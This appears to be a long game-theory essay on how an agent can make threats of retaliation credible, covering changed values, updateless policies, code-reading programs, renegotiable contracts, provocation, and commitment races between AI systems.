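These results don't transfer directly to the attack game, where A and B have different roles and As compete only with other As. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the stability test of Dekel and colleagues to games of this kind. But efficiency alone doesn't determine whether B stays out or A yields, because switching from either outcome to the other leaves one player worse off by 6.

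How visible preferences must be for retaliators to spread depends on how common retaliators already are. Suppose B sees an A's preferences with probability q and otherwise goes by how common retaliators are. While they are rare, B attacks every A whose preferences it can't see. A retaliator then gets 10q on average and a yielder gets 4, so retaliators spread only if q is above 0.4. Once retaliators make up more than 6/11 of As, B attacks only the As it sees are yielders. A retaliator then gets 10 and a yielder gets 10 − 6q on average, so retaliators do better at any q above zero.

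If one attacker in ten can't be deterred, retaliators need q above 0.44 to spread from small numbers, but only above about 0.07 to remain common. So maintaining a general expectation of retaliation takes much less checking than establishing one.

### Imitators

The threshold of 0.4 assumes that only a committed A can show signs of commitment. If an uncommitted A can bluff, and its bluff succeeds with probability i, it gets 10 when the bluff succeeds and 4 when it fails, for an average of 4 + 6i. A real commitment is then better only if q is above 0.4 + 0.6i. If half of all bluffs succeed, q has to exceed 0.7. If they always succeed, a real commitment can't do better than a bluff, since the bluffer also keeps B away and never has to retaliate.

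B will also ignore the signs if too few of the As that show them are really committed, because it stays out only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 6/11. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton assume that players know each other's utility functions, and suggest that players could learn them through repeated play. But they acknowledge that the assumption is substantial, because players often have reason to send false signals.

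Frank's answer to imitation was to look for involuntary signs of honesty, such as blushing. Such a sign can work even if it is imperfect. In the trust game, suppose that half of trustees are honest, and that 80 percent of honest trustees but only 20 percent of dishonest ones show the sign. Four out of five trustees who show it are then honest. A truster gains 1 from an honest trustee and loses 1 to a dishonest one, so it trusts only those who show the sign. An honest trustee gets 1 when trusted and a dishonest one gets 2, so they average 0.8 and 0.4 respectively.

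If more than four fifths of trustees are honest, the truster does best to trust everyone, and dishonest trustees then get 2 while honest ones get 1. Honesty would therefore tend to spread only up to about that point. Honest trustees' advantage also depends on how well dishonest ones can imitate the sign. If 40 percent of dishonest trustees could show it and the truster still relied on it, dishonest trustees would do as well on average as honest ones.

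Scrutiny and manipulation may both improve over time. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports Frank's argument that evolution will favor more scrutiny when meeting a cheat is more harmful. By a parallel argument, it should favor more manipulation when successful cheating brings larger gains. Each side could then have to keep improving just to hold its position, but one side could also gain a lasting advantage.

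Joseph Harrington published a critical comment on Frank's model in 1989, and Frank's reply appeared the same year. The example above has its own difficulty explaining how honesty gets started. If fewer than a fifth of trustees are honest, most of those who show the sign are dishonest, so the truster trusts nobody and having a conscience brings no benefit. If no dishonest person ever showed the sign, a truster could safely trust even the only honest person in the population. So unless the sign is nearly impossible to fake, Frank's kind of explanation works much better for how honesty stays common than for how it becomes common.

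### What B has to check

If A has changed its values, B has to check A's new utility function and how competently A pursues it. The size of the change matters because a penalty for yielding of less than 4 wouldn't make A retaliate. Competence matters because A might not notice an attack, or might try to retaliate and fail. If A's attempts succeed only half the time, B expects to gain 0.5 by attacking, so it will attack however large A's penalty for yielding is.

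If A has committed to a policy, B has to know what A would do after an attack. But if A's threat has always worked, nobody has attacked A, and its record looks the same whether it would retaliate or yield. Values may be easier to detect because they can affect other behaviour. A vengeful A might spend small sums to punish minor slights, and B could see this without attacking. But an A with unchanged values could do the same to appear vengeful, if keeping B away was worth more to it than the money it spent.

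If A works out its own policy, B must also know A's prior beliefs to predict what A will do. Suppose A is updateless and chooses between always retaliating and always yielding. Even if B is certain to detect the policy, A retaliates only if it thinks that fewer than 60 percent of attackers are undeterrable. B could therefore be quite sure that A is updateless and still mispredict its behaviour by misjudging its prior. An A with a penalty of 5 retaliates regardless of how many attackers it thinks are undeterrable.

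A's policy also depends on how likely A thinks B is to detect it, so B has to know what A expects B to notice. It is consistent for A to retaliate because it expects B to detect a policy of retaliation, but also for A to yield because it doesn't expect that.

A fixed rule such as "retaliate after every attack" avoids these problems and can be easier to check than either a utility function or an updateless agent's reasoning, but it covers only one kind of situation. DiGiovanni and colleagues find a similar trade-off when more complex strategies carry larger penalties. In a single game, the stable strategy is a fixed action, the one played in the ordinary Nash equilibrium. But when players meet in many different games and each game-specific rule carries a large enough penalty, their simulated populations settle on caring about other players' payoffs. The penalties in this model fall on the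 agent itself, but someone checking the agent would probably face the same trade-off, because one utility function covers many games while a list of fixed rules needs an entry for each.

### Programs that read each other's code

B would have less to infer if it could read A's decision procedure. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that takes the other player's code as input and chooses an act. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to switch programs.

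*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example, credited to McAfee, of a program that compares the other player's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, they both cooperate and get 3. A player who wants the 4 for defecting against a cooperator has to submit a different program. The other player's program then defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. The game is played only once, and neither player has changed its values.

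B can also learn from A's code what A would do in situations that never arise. A's program has to contain an instruction for what to do after an attack, and B can read it without attacking. If the instruction is to retaliate, B does not attack, so the instruction never runs.

The example works only because the two programs are the same character for character. If one player adds a blank line, both programs defect, even though the line changes nothing else they do. A more flexible program might run the other player's program to see what it would do, but if both programs do this, each has to wait for the other and neither may ever finish. Work on program games normally assumes that all the programs finish. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also assume that players can read each other's code exactly and can check whether it follows a given template. They suggest that some real commitments could come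 close to this, such as a climate law that takes effect only if other countries pass certain laws, or a contract that runs automatically on a blockchain.

Even perfect access to the code doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In another of their examples, two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Each has a favourite time slot, and a third slot is acceptable to both. Each person expects the other to submit a program that gives way to a stubborn one, so each submits a program that always insists on its owner's favourite. The two programs insist on different slots and no meeting takes place. Each could read the other, but both people had fixed their programs before they knew what the other had submitted. (The paper's remedy is a program that can renegotiate after a clash like this.)

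### Whether a changed goal is easier to verify

Most agents don't have a short program that others can read, so it would help if others could check something simpler. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* raises this possibility. The agenda sets out plans for 2026 and beyond at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems.

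The question comes up because of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave each at least as well off however they would have bargained otherwise. For example, two parties might agree to settle a failed negotiation by a simulated war instead of a real one. But a party that no longer fears a real war might make higher demands, so the other side will want proof that it hasn't raised them. In the framework DiGiovanni developed with Clifton and Macé, getting that proof means checking exactly how a party's commitment would have responded to other commitments, including ones nobody made.

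A surrogate goal might let other parties verify an AI's actual goals instead of what it would have done in different circumstances. Such a goal is an added preference against some harmless event, meant to make that event the target of threats. DiGiovanni asks whether developers could give their AI a surrogate goal, leave all the bargaining to it, and let others "simply verify the goal modification". An AI that really dislikes the harmless event has something to lose when someone threatens to bring it about, so it has its own reason not to make reckless demands.

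The agenda leaves this open but gives a reason for doubt. If the developers choose the AI's demands before they add the surrogate goal, they can demand more because they don't care about threats against the harmless event. They might also have trained the AI to bargain harder years earlier because they planned to add the goal. Inspecting the goal wouldn't reveal this, so the other side would have to work out how the developers would have trained the AI if they had not expected to use a surrogate goal, which is again a question about something that never happened. A changed goal therefore seems easier to verify only if the AI itself makes the important bargaining decisions after the change, and others can verify that it does.

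## Renegotiation after the fact

Once B has attacked, A gets 4 more by yielding than by retaliating, and B gets 11 more if A yields. Both sides therefore have a reason to drop A's commitment to retaliate just when A is supposed to carry it out. Economists have mostly studied this problem in contracts, where someone hires an agent with different incentives and can later change the terms.

### Tearing up the manager's contract

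Suppose A hires a manager to respond to attacks and promises her 1 if she retaliates and nothing if she yields. She would retaliate, so B should stay out. But if B attacks, A can offer her 2 to yield. She gains 1 by accepting, and A ends up with 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 0 − 1 = −1. B can foresee this, so it attacks.

Promising the manager more for retaliating wouldn't help. Payments between her and A don't change their total, which is 4 if she yields and 0 if she retaliates, so they can always agree to yield and share the difference. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) make this point generally in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. A contract with a third party can deter someone only by prescribing an act that would leave the two parties to the contract with less in total. If the time for that act comes, they have reason to rewrite the contract, so it has no strategic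 effect if nothing hinders renegotiation.

Schelling's house buyer, who forfeits $5,000 to a third party if he pays more than $16,000, has the same problem. Suppose the seller holds out for $18,000. If the buyer walks away, the third party gets nothing, so it should accept $500 to cancel the bet. The buyer then pays a total of $18,500 for a house he values at $20,000. A seller who expects this has no reason to come down to $16,000.

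The parties can't easily rule out renegotiation by law. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, note that courts don't usually interfere when both parties agree to replace their contract. Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, contrast contracts with capital investment, which a firm can't undo so easily. If a firm builds a large factory to deter a rival, the factory is still there after the rival enters.

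### Why some contracts survive

In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont (1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. The firm and the workers can't commit not to renegotiate after the rival enters. If they have the same information, the contract doesn't deter entry. But if one side knows something the other doesn't, the firm may keep producing more after entry than it otherwise would, because a deal to cut output could give the informed side a reason to misreport what it knows.

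For example, suppose the attack game is changed so that retaliating leaves A with 3 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones. Only A learns which conditions hold, and only after the attack. A has agreed to pay a bank 2 if A yields. In good conditions A retaliates, because 3 is more than the 4 − 2 it would get by yielding. In bad conditions it yields and pays the bank.

Suppose conditions are good and A asks the bank to take 0.5 instead of 2. Both would gain, since the bank gets nothing if A retaliates. But A would like to make the same request in bad conditions, when the bank would otherwise receive 2. If the bank suspects that conditions are bad, it refuses, and A retaliates. B therefore stays out if the chance of good conditions is above 6/11.

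A forfeit of 5 would make A retaliate in bad conditions too if it were enforced, but the bank would then expect to get nothing in either case. It would therefore let A off for 0.5 whatever the conditions, and B would attack. The smaller forfeit stays in place because the bank has something to lose by reducing it. Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar result for a firm whose costs may be low or high. No renegotiable contract can make the firm fight a new rival in both cases, and with high costs it has to let the rival in peacefully.

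The third party might instead be unable to see what the other player did. In one example from Gerratana and Koçkesen's 2009 paper, a responder gets 1 from accepting a low offer, 3 from accepting a high offer and 0 from rejecting a low one. She would normally accept a low offer, so she is offered the low one. Suppose she signs a contract to pay the third party 1 if she accepts an offer and nothing if she rejects it. After a low offer she gets 0 either way, so she may as well reject it. After a high offer she accepts and keeps 2.

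If she receives a low offer, she and the third party would both gain by lowering the fee for accepting to 0.5. But the third party can't see the offer. If the offer was high, she would have accepted and paid 1 anyway, so agreeing to 0.5 would cost the third party money. It can therefore refuse, and her threat to reject low offers remains credible. To use this in the attack game, A would need a third party that could see the retaliation but not the attack, which must be rare. Gerratana and Koçkesen also give an example in which the contract again has no effect, even though the other player's move is hidden from the third party.

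A contract can also survive if its parties have no way to share the gain from rewriting it. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993), in *Commitment Value of Contracts Under Renegotiation Constraints*, study games in which everyone sees the opponent's move before renegotiation, but the player and the third party can't transfer utility to each other. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen, the paper shows that renegotiable contracts still commit the player in some of these games. For example, if A's manager wanted revenge and nothing A could give her would make up for missing it, A couldn't get her to agree to a new contract.

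### Secret changes

The parties may also secretly rewrite the contract before the opponent moves. In the market with two firms, firm 1's owner can earn 18 by hiring a manager who loves sales, because firm 2 then cuts its output to 3. But if firm 2 is going to sell 3, the owner would earn the most, 20.25, by selling 4.5 instead of 6. She and the manager can secretly change the contract and share the extra 2.25. If firm 2 expects this, it has no reason to respond to the announced contract.

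A contract that its parties can change in secret is much like one that outsiders never saw. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asks whether such hidden contracts can commit anyone, and finds that under certain conditions they don't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. The main conditions are that everyone knows some contract would solve the ordinary problems of motivating the agent, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, hidden contracts can change the outcomes. In the market, the only Nash equilibrium is for each firm to sell 4, so under Katz's conditions a hidden contract leaves firm 1 with its original 16.

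The attack game has a Nash equilibrium in which B stays out, so Katz's result doesn't exclude deterrence there. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that hiring a delegate can be informative even if the contract is hidden. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting for himself would accept $1, so he would have no reason to pay a delegate to do the same. If he does pay for one, the proposer can reasonably infer that the delegate has instructions to refuse $1, and so offers $5. But Koçkesen and Ok assume that the responder can't change those instructions once play has started. If he could, he would want to change them as soon as he was offered $1.

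In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) study contracts that principals announce publicly but can always renegotiate secretly with agents who have private information. They find that whether an announcement commits a principal depends on how the opposing agent's action affects the principal and on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements, meaning that each agent wants to do more when the other does. Firms that compete by choosing quantities usually cut their output when a rival expands, while firms that compete on price usually raise their prices when a rival does. So a contract that commits a firm in one kind of market may not do so in another.

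### When no principal remains

An A that has changed its own values is in the manager's position, but without an owner who can offer it new terms. With a penalty of 5, it does not want to drop its commitment. The old A would have wanted to, but it no longer exists to propose it. Changing one's values is therefore more like building a factory than signing a contract, because there is no other party to renegotiate with.

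After attacking, B can still offer to pay A to yield. Suppose B makes a single final offer of x, and both of A's utility functions count each unit of payment as 1. If A accepts, A gets 4 + x and B gets 6 − x. B gains 11 by preventing retaliation, so once it has attacked, it would pay almost 11. But if B foresees having to pay 6 or more, it has nothing to gain from attacking. So A is safe only if it would refuse every x below 6.

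With a bonus of w for retaliating, A accepts if 4 + x is more than w, so B has to pay about w − 4. The attack is profitable as long as w − 4 is below 6, so the bonus has to reach 10 to remove the profit. With a penalty of p for yielding, A accepts if 4 − p + x is more than 0, so B has to pay about p − 4. The attack is again profitable until p reaches 10, where B breaks even. B loses by attacking if the penalty is larger.

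| Change in A's values | Least that B must pay | B's payoff from attacking | A's payoff by original values | Does A still prefer peace to a fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Bonus of 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 | No, it is indifferent |
| Bonus of 12 | 8 | −2 | 10 (B stays out) | No, it prefers the fight |
| Penalty of 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Penalty of 11 | 7 | −1 | 10 (B stays out) | Yes |

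The penalty of 5 and the bonus of 7 each deterred B when it couldn't make an offer, but now B attacks and pays A to yield. These changes still help A a little, because B has to pay something, whereas an A with its original values would yield for nothing. (If the penalty of 5 were a sum of money that A had to forfeit, B would still pay 1, but A would end up with 4 + 1 − 5 = 0, and would have done better without it.)

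The bonus has to reach 10 because A and B have 10 between them after any settlement, the same total as in peace. To leave B with nothing, A has to hold out for all 10. With a bonus, A holds out for as much as it thinks the fight is worth, so it has to value the fight at 10, as highly as peace. A penalty instead makes A hold out by lowering the value of yielding.

The conflict between resisting offers and preferring peace depends on the exact payoffs. If attacking reduced B's payoff by 1 whatever happened afterwards, a settlement would leave only 9 to divide. A bonus of 9 would then be enough to make A resist offers, and A would still prefer peace. The thresholds also assume that B has all the bargaining power. With a penalty of 5, any payment between 1 and 11 is better for both than retaliation. If they split the gain equally, B pays 6 and gains nothing from attacking, so even this small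 penalty protects A. But it would be unwise to rely on an equal split when designing such a change, and a larger penalty does no harm as long as nobody attacks.

### Refusing settlements by policy

An updateless A can get the same protection without changing its values. Before B moves, A considers policies of the form "accept any offer of at least T, and otherwise retaliate". If T is below 6, B attacks and pays T, leaving A with 4 + T, which is less than 10. If T is 6 or a little more, B stays out and A gets 10. So A should refuse every settlement that would leave B better off than if B had not attacked, but it can accept the rest because they give B no reason to attack.

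Under this policy, if B attacks because it has misjudged A, the two can still settle on any payment between 6 and 11. If they settle on 7, for instance, B loses 1 instead of 5 and A gets 11 instead of 0. A has worked out in advance how it will renegotiate, somewhat like the programs mentioned earlier that renegotiate after a clash.

Against this B, an A with a penalty of just over 10 accepts and refuses almost exactly the same offers as the updateless A. The two behave differently if attackers vary in how much they would gain. Suppose another attacker would get only 1 if A yielded, and attacks by mistake. It would pay up to 6 to prevent retaliation, which would leave it with a loss of 5. The updateless A accepts anything from 1 upwards, so it gets at least 5. An A with a penalty of 11 won't settle for less than 7, so it retaliates and gets 0. An attacker that would gain 9 could pay 7 to the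 A with a penalty of 11 and still make a profit, while the updateless A would ask for 9. But the updateless A can only adjust its demands in this way if it knows what each attacker would gain. If it underestimates the gain, it will accept offers that make attacking worthwhile.

Refusing low offers has a downside if some opponents can't be deterred from attacking and can't pay much. Suppose this is true of one opponent in ten, who can pay only 3. If A refuses 3 from everyone, it gets 10 against nine tenths of opponents and 0 against the rest, for an average of 9. If A accepts 3 from everyone, they all attack and it gets 7. Refusing is therefore better as long as fewer than 30 percent of opponents can't be deterred.

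A can do even better by sometimes accepting an offer of 3. If A accepts with probability a, B expects 3a − 5(1 − a) from attacking and offering 3, which is negative when a is below 5/8. Accepting with probability just under 5/8 still deters everyone who can be deterred and raises A's average to about 9.4. As with randomised retaliation, no ranking of outcomes would make A strictly prefer this mixture.

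This works only if B predicts that A will refuse. If B expects A to take any reasonable offer, B will attack and offer 2, and A's refusal will leave A with 0 and B with −5. B therefore has to verify how an updateless agent responds to offers as well as to attacks.

A also has to follow its policy without reconsidering, which is harder when B can pay. Without an offer, A gives up 4 by retaliating. If B offers 5, A gives up 9, and by its own values it would much rather settle. An A with a penalty of 11 isn't tempted, because it values the same settlement at −2. If the updateless A does start to compare its acts one by one, it will prefer yielding for nothing to retaliating, so a B that expects A to reconsider doesn't have to offer anything.

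## Exploitation by provocation, disguise and earlier commitment

A commitment that deters B from attacking may give a third party, C, a reason to attack. Suppose C wants A and B to fight, and can attack A in a way that looks like B's work. If C knows that A retaliates, it can start a fight whenever it likes. A then gets 0 and B gets −5, though B did nothing.

Unlike the undeterrable attackers considered so far, who attack whatever A does, C attacks only because A retaliates. A therefore has to allow for attacks that its own commitment causes. These harm A as much as the same share of undeterrable attackers would. So if everyone else stays out, always retaliating is still better for A than yielding as long as C stages attacks in fewer than 60 percent of encounters.

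The randomised threat just strong enough to deter B may also deter C, because staging an attack would then get C the fight it wants only about 55 percent of the time. C has no reason to stage an attack if its loss from doing so exceeds about 55 percent of the fight's value to C.

### Staged attacks

States do disguise their attacks as those of other states. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites American authorities who said that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in a cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Defenders also blame the wrong state when nobody has tried to frame it. In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for attacks on its networks that came through Abu Dhabi, and the US sent a strike team there. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco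 and Israel.

In their model, a defender sees unreliable evidence of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty party. One attacker can imitate the others. Other things being equal, it imitates those who are more aggressive or whose attacks are easier to detect and identify, because the defender is more willing to believe evidence against them. This imitator wants to escape punishment, while C wants a fight. But C also needs A to believe the evidence, so the same targets should suit C.

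If A has changed its values, a larger change makes it easier for C to provoke. Suppose A has a penalty for yielding to B and thinks B was the attacker with probability p. With a penalty of 5, A expects 4 − 5p from yielding and 0 from retaliating, so it retaliates only if p is above 0.8. With the penalty of 11 that protects A from bribes after an attack, it retaliates if p is above 4/11, or about 0.36, so it will sometimes strike B while thinking that B is probably innocent.

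An A that chooses by policy can decide directly how much evidence to require. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender gains by committing in advance, but that when the source of an attack is especially unclear, the best commitment may be to retaliate less than an uncommitted defender would. Changed values could do the same only if the penalty varied with the evidence.

A provocateur can also succeed without attacking anyone or hiding who it is. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström study two players who each choose to be hawkish or dovish without knowing how much the other loses by being hawkish. Suppose a moderate player who is hawkish loses 1 against a dove and 2 against a hawk. If it is dovish, it loses nothing against a dove and 3 against a hawk. It will be hawkish only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be hawkish too. An extremist who knows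 one player's preferences and wants that player to be hawkish can send a public message that makes each player expect aggression from the other. Both then become more hawkish, although the message hasn't changed anyone's payoffs.

Even the most hawkish players would be better off without this extremist, because they too want the other side to be dovish. But neither player can gain by being the only one to ignore the message. The two may not trust each other to ignore it, and a player who does not respond to a provocation may look weak.

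A dislike of backing down makes this worse. If the moderate player comes to count being dovish against a hawk as a loss of 5 instead of 3, it turns hawkish once it thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other is hawkish. (The extremist can't do this if each side prefers to back down when the other is aggressive.)

Baliga and Sjöström give the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament as an example of provocation. They say Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored the militants who carried it out. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, which took pressure off the militants. In Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, Baliga explains that provocateurs want to draw their target into a bigger fight that will make it withdraw, which they don't expect one small attack to do.

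### New things to threaten

Others can threaten anything an agent comes to care about. Suppose C can disable A's means of retaliation just before an attack, which would force A to yield, and C demands payment for not doing so. By A's original values, yielding would reduce its payoff from 10 to 4, so it would pay at most 6. With a penalty of 11 for yielding, that payoff falls to −7, so A would pay up to 17. If C asks for 16, A pays and is left with −6 by its original values, which is worse than any outcome in the attack game.

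A bonus for retaliating makes A exploitable in a similar way. By A's original values, retaliating is worth 0 and yielding is worth 4, so a bonus of 7 makes A prefer retaliating by 3. After an attack, anyone who could stop A from retaliating could charge A almost 3 for permission, and A would be paying for an outcome that is worse by its original values.

An updateless A still has its original values, so C can't threaten anything that it couldn't have threatened before. (An agent that adopts a surrogate goal takes on a new vulnerability of this kind on purpose.)

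### Posing as an exception

An agent that makes exceptions can avoid some pointless fights, but others may pretend to qualify for an exception. Suppose A has ten encounters, eight with attackers who respond to A's policy and two with attackers who don't. A can tell them apart, perhaps because the two unresponsive attackers cannot learn its policy.

| What A does | From eight responsive attackers | From two unresponsive attackers | Total |
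|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its original values and yields | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Always retaliates, out of changed values | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows a policy of yielding only to the unresponsive | 80 | 8 | 88 |

The exception raises A's total from 80 to 88. But a responsive attacker who can pass as unresponsive gets 6 by attacking instead of 0 by staying out, and A gets 4 instead of 10. If a share d of the eight responsive attackers can do this, A's total is 88 − 48d, which is below 80 when d exceeds one sixth. A is therefore still better off with the exception if one of the eight is an impostor, with a total of 82, but worse off if two are, with a total of 76.

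We shouldn't treat d as fixed, because any responsive attacker would accept a loss of up to 6 for a disguise that was sure to work. For example, it might hide that it had read A's announcement. The exception may therefore work well at first and become less valuable as attackers learn about it.

A could make the exception less generous by retaliating with probability just over 6/11 against attackers who seem unresponsive. Impostors would then stay out, and A would get about 83.6 however good the disguises were. When d is above 1/11, this is better than always yielding to such attackers.

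The table compares a selective policy with an unselective change of values, so the difference of 8 doesn't show that policies are better. A would also get 80 with a blanket policy of retaliation. Changed values could include the same exception as the selective policy, if the penalty for yielding applied only when the attacker could have known about it. A would then get 88 with no impostors and 88 − 48d with them. The routes differ more in how A can respond when impostors become common. A policy can include a condition that ends the exception if there are too many impostors. If A's penalty had a fixed exception, A would have to change its values again, though it would have reason to, since it still prefers peace to yielding.

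Some attackers might become unresponsive instead of pretending to be. If an attacker commits to attacking before it learns A's policy, that policy can no longer influence it, and no inspection will expose it as an impostor. If all eight did this, A would yield ten times and get 40, the same as if A had made no commitment.

### Racing to commit

Such an attacker wins by committing before A's policy can affect it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this can start a race in which each side tries to bind itself as early as possible. The argument concerns agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats themselves. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control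 what the others do.

Suppose A plans to check whether B has already bound itself to attack, and to bind itself to retaliate only if B hasn't. If B has bound itself, checking lets A get 4 instead of 0. But if B knows about this plan, it will bind itself before A checks, and will get 6. If B knew that A would bind itself without checking, B would stay out and A would get 10. So A has reason to commit before it learns anything about B, and B has reason to commit before A does. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, B attacks and A retaliates, leaving A with 0 and B with −5.

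According to Kokotajlo, which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not necessarily on which commits earlier in time. An agent that works out what its opponent will do is in much the same position as one that sees the opponent do it. An agent may therefore want to commit before it has thought very much.

Agents can use either route in this race. A could quickly give itself a penalty for yielding, or settle on a policy of retaliating. Kokotajlo points out that a real agent has to decide how long to think about game theory before it becomes updateless. Agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing early. An agent that does so may end up with a badly chosen desire or a policy based on poor prior beliefs.

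Committing hastily can be disastrous even if both sides only want to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand for more than its opponent would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

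For example, suppose the two are dividing ten units of a resource. Each unit is worth 1 to the first system and 2 to the second, but the second has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives each system five units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 6.7 units and the second about 3.3, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum payoff, which is 10. If each system insists on the solution that favours it, together they demand 11.7 units. Each also regards the other's demand as bullying and is committed to punishing it, so they go to war.

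Adding an escape clause to a commitment may not solve this. DiGiovanni considers two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, where neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Each could promise to lower its demand if the other turned out to have made an incompatible commitment. But a system that knows about the other's clause has reason to make a high demand and wait for the clause to take effect. Each may therefore prefer to leave the clause out.

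People seldom fall into such extreme conflicts, which may be a reason to doubt that the problem is serious. Kokotajlo replies that people can't easily commit themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its code, and its threats might be more credible. He is not certain that the problem is big. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

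The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed in April 2025 that each side could resist the other's influence by committing before simulating it. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Information that others can exploit

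Updateless agents may not avoid these races, even though they already follow the policy that looked best in advance. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that they face a trade-off between using information and being exploited through it. An agent that lets its act depend on what it learns can respond well to the situation, but it also gives others a way to influence the act, as B influenced A when A planned to check before committing. Soto's own example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, avoids a crash but encourages the other to drive straight on.

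The same trade-off applies to facts that an agent could work out by thinking. Suppose that in the counterfactual mugging, Omega checks whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even instead of tossing a coin. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has reason to adopt a policy of paying. If it calculates the digit and lets its choice depend on the answer, it will refuse when asked to pay, and so lose the prize it could have won had the digit been different. But knowing the digit could be useful for other purposes.

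Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on all the information, others can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent has chosen in advance to ignore some of what it learns.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it responds to each piece of information as its earlier self would have wanted. An example from Baliga and colleagues gives this reply some support. A defender sees a suspicious signal after three quarters of attacks, and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The attacker gains a third as much from attacking as it would lose from retaliation. The defender has made no commitment, and is willing to retaliate only if it thinks an attack was at least 50% likely. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks a quarter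 of the time.

The defender then learns to recognise a snippet of code that appears only in real attacks, and finds it in a quarter of them. When the snippet is missing, the defender has more reason to suspect a false alarm and is less willing to retaliate. Attacks therefore happen a third of the time, up from a quarter.

But if the defender could commit in advance, the discovery would help it. Before the discovery, it would have to retaliate after two thirds of suspicious signals to deter the attacker. Afterwards, it could retaliate whenever it found the snippet and after only a third of the other suspicious signals. With no attacks, it would retaliate by mistake one twelfth of the time instead of one sixth.

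Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn freely. But they must decide in advance which information will affect their actions, and no rule for deciding this works for every set of prior beliefs. The committed defender could choose well because it knew the error rates and the attacker's payoffs. An agent that commits early may be badly wrong about these, and two agents with different priors may adopt policies that conflict.

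One commenter suggested that agents should update on what they calculate but not on what they observe. Thinking would then never put them at a disadvantage by their own standards, so they would have no reason to rush to commit. The commenter accepted that this gives up some gains, as in the mugging with the digit of pi. Soto doubts that calculations and observations can always be separated, and thinks that other agents may be unwilling to give up the same gains.

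Another commenter proposed answering a driver who has committed to going straight by also going straight, just often enough that the commitment leaves that driver worse off on average. In the attack game, A would use its randomised threat even against a B that had already bound itself. If B foresaw this, it would have no reason to bind itself. But if B had bound itself because it expected A to yield, A would get about 1.8 on average instead of 4. Soto adds that the other side might have its own idea of fairness and punish A for using a different one. The proposal seems good against opponents who think carefully about A's policy before they commit, but commitment races discourage such thinking.

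Greater intelligence may not be enough to solve the problem. Soto compares it to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents may find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a larger share for themselves. Soto therefore thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent AI systems would coordinate easily and avoid commitment races. DiGiovanni is more optimistic. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* says that DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

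## Undoing the change, and what the original values lose

Suppose A gives itself a penalty of 5 for yielding, and years later the only attackers left are ones it can't deter. A retaliates against each of them and gets 0, although it could get 4 by yielding. By its original values, it should now remove the penalty.

But A judges removing the penalty by its modified values, and by those values it would lose 1 per attack. It would give up almost that much to keep the penalty. If A instead had a bonus of 12 for retaliating, it would give up almost 8 per attack to keep the bonus.

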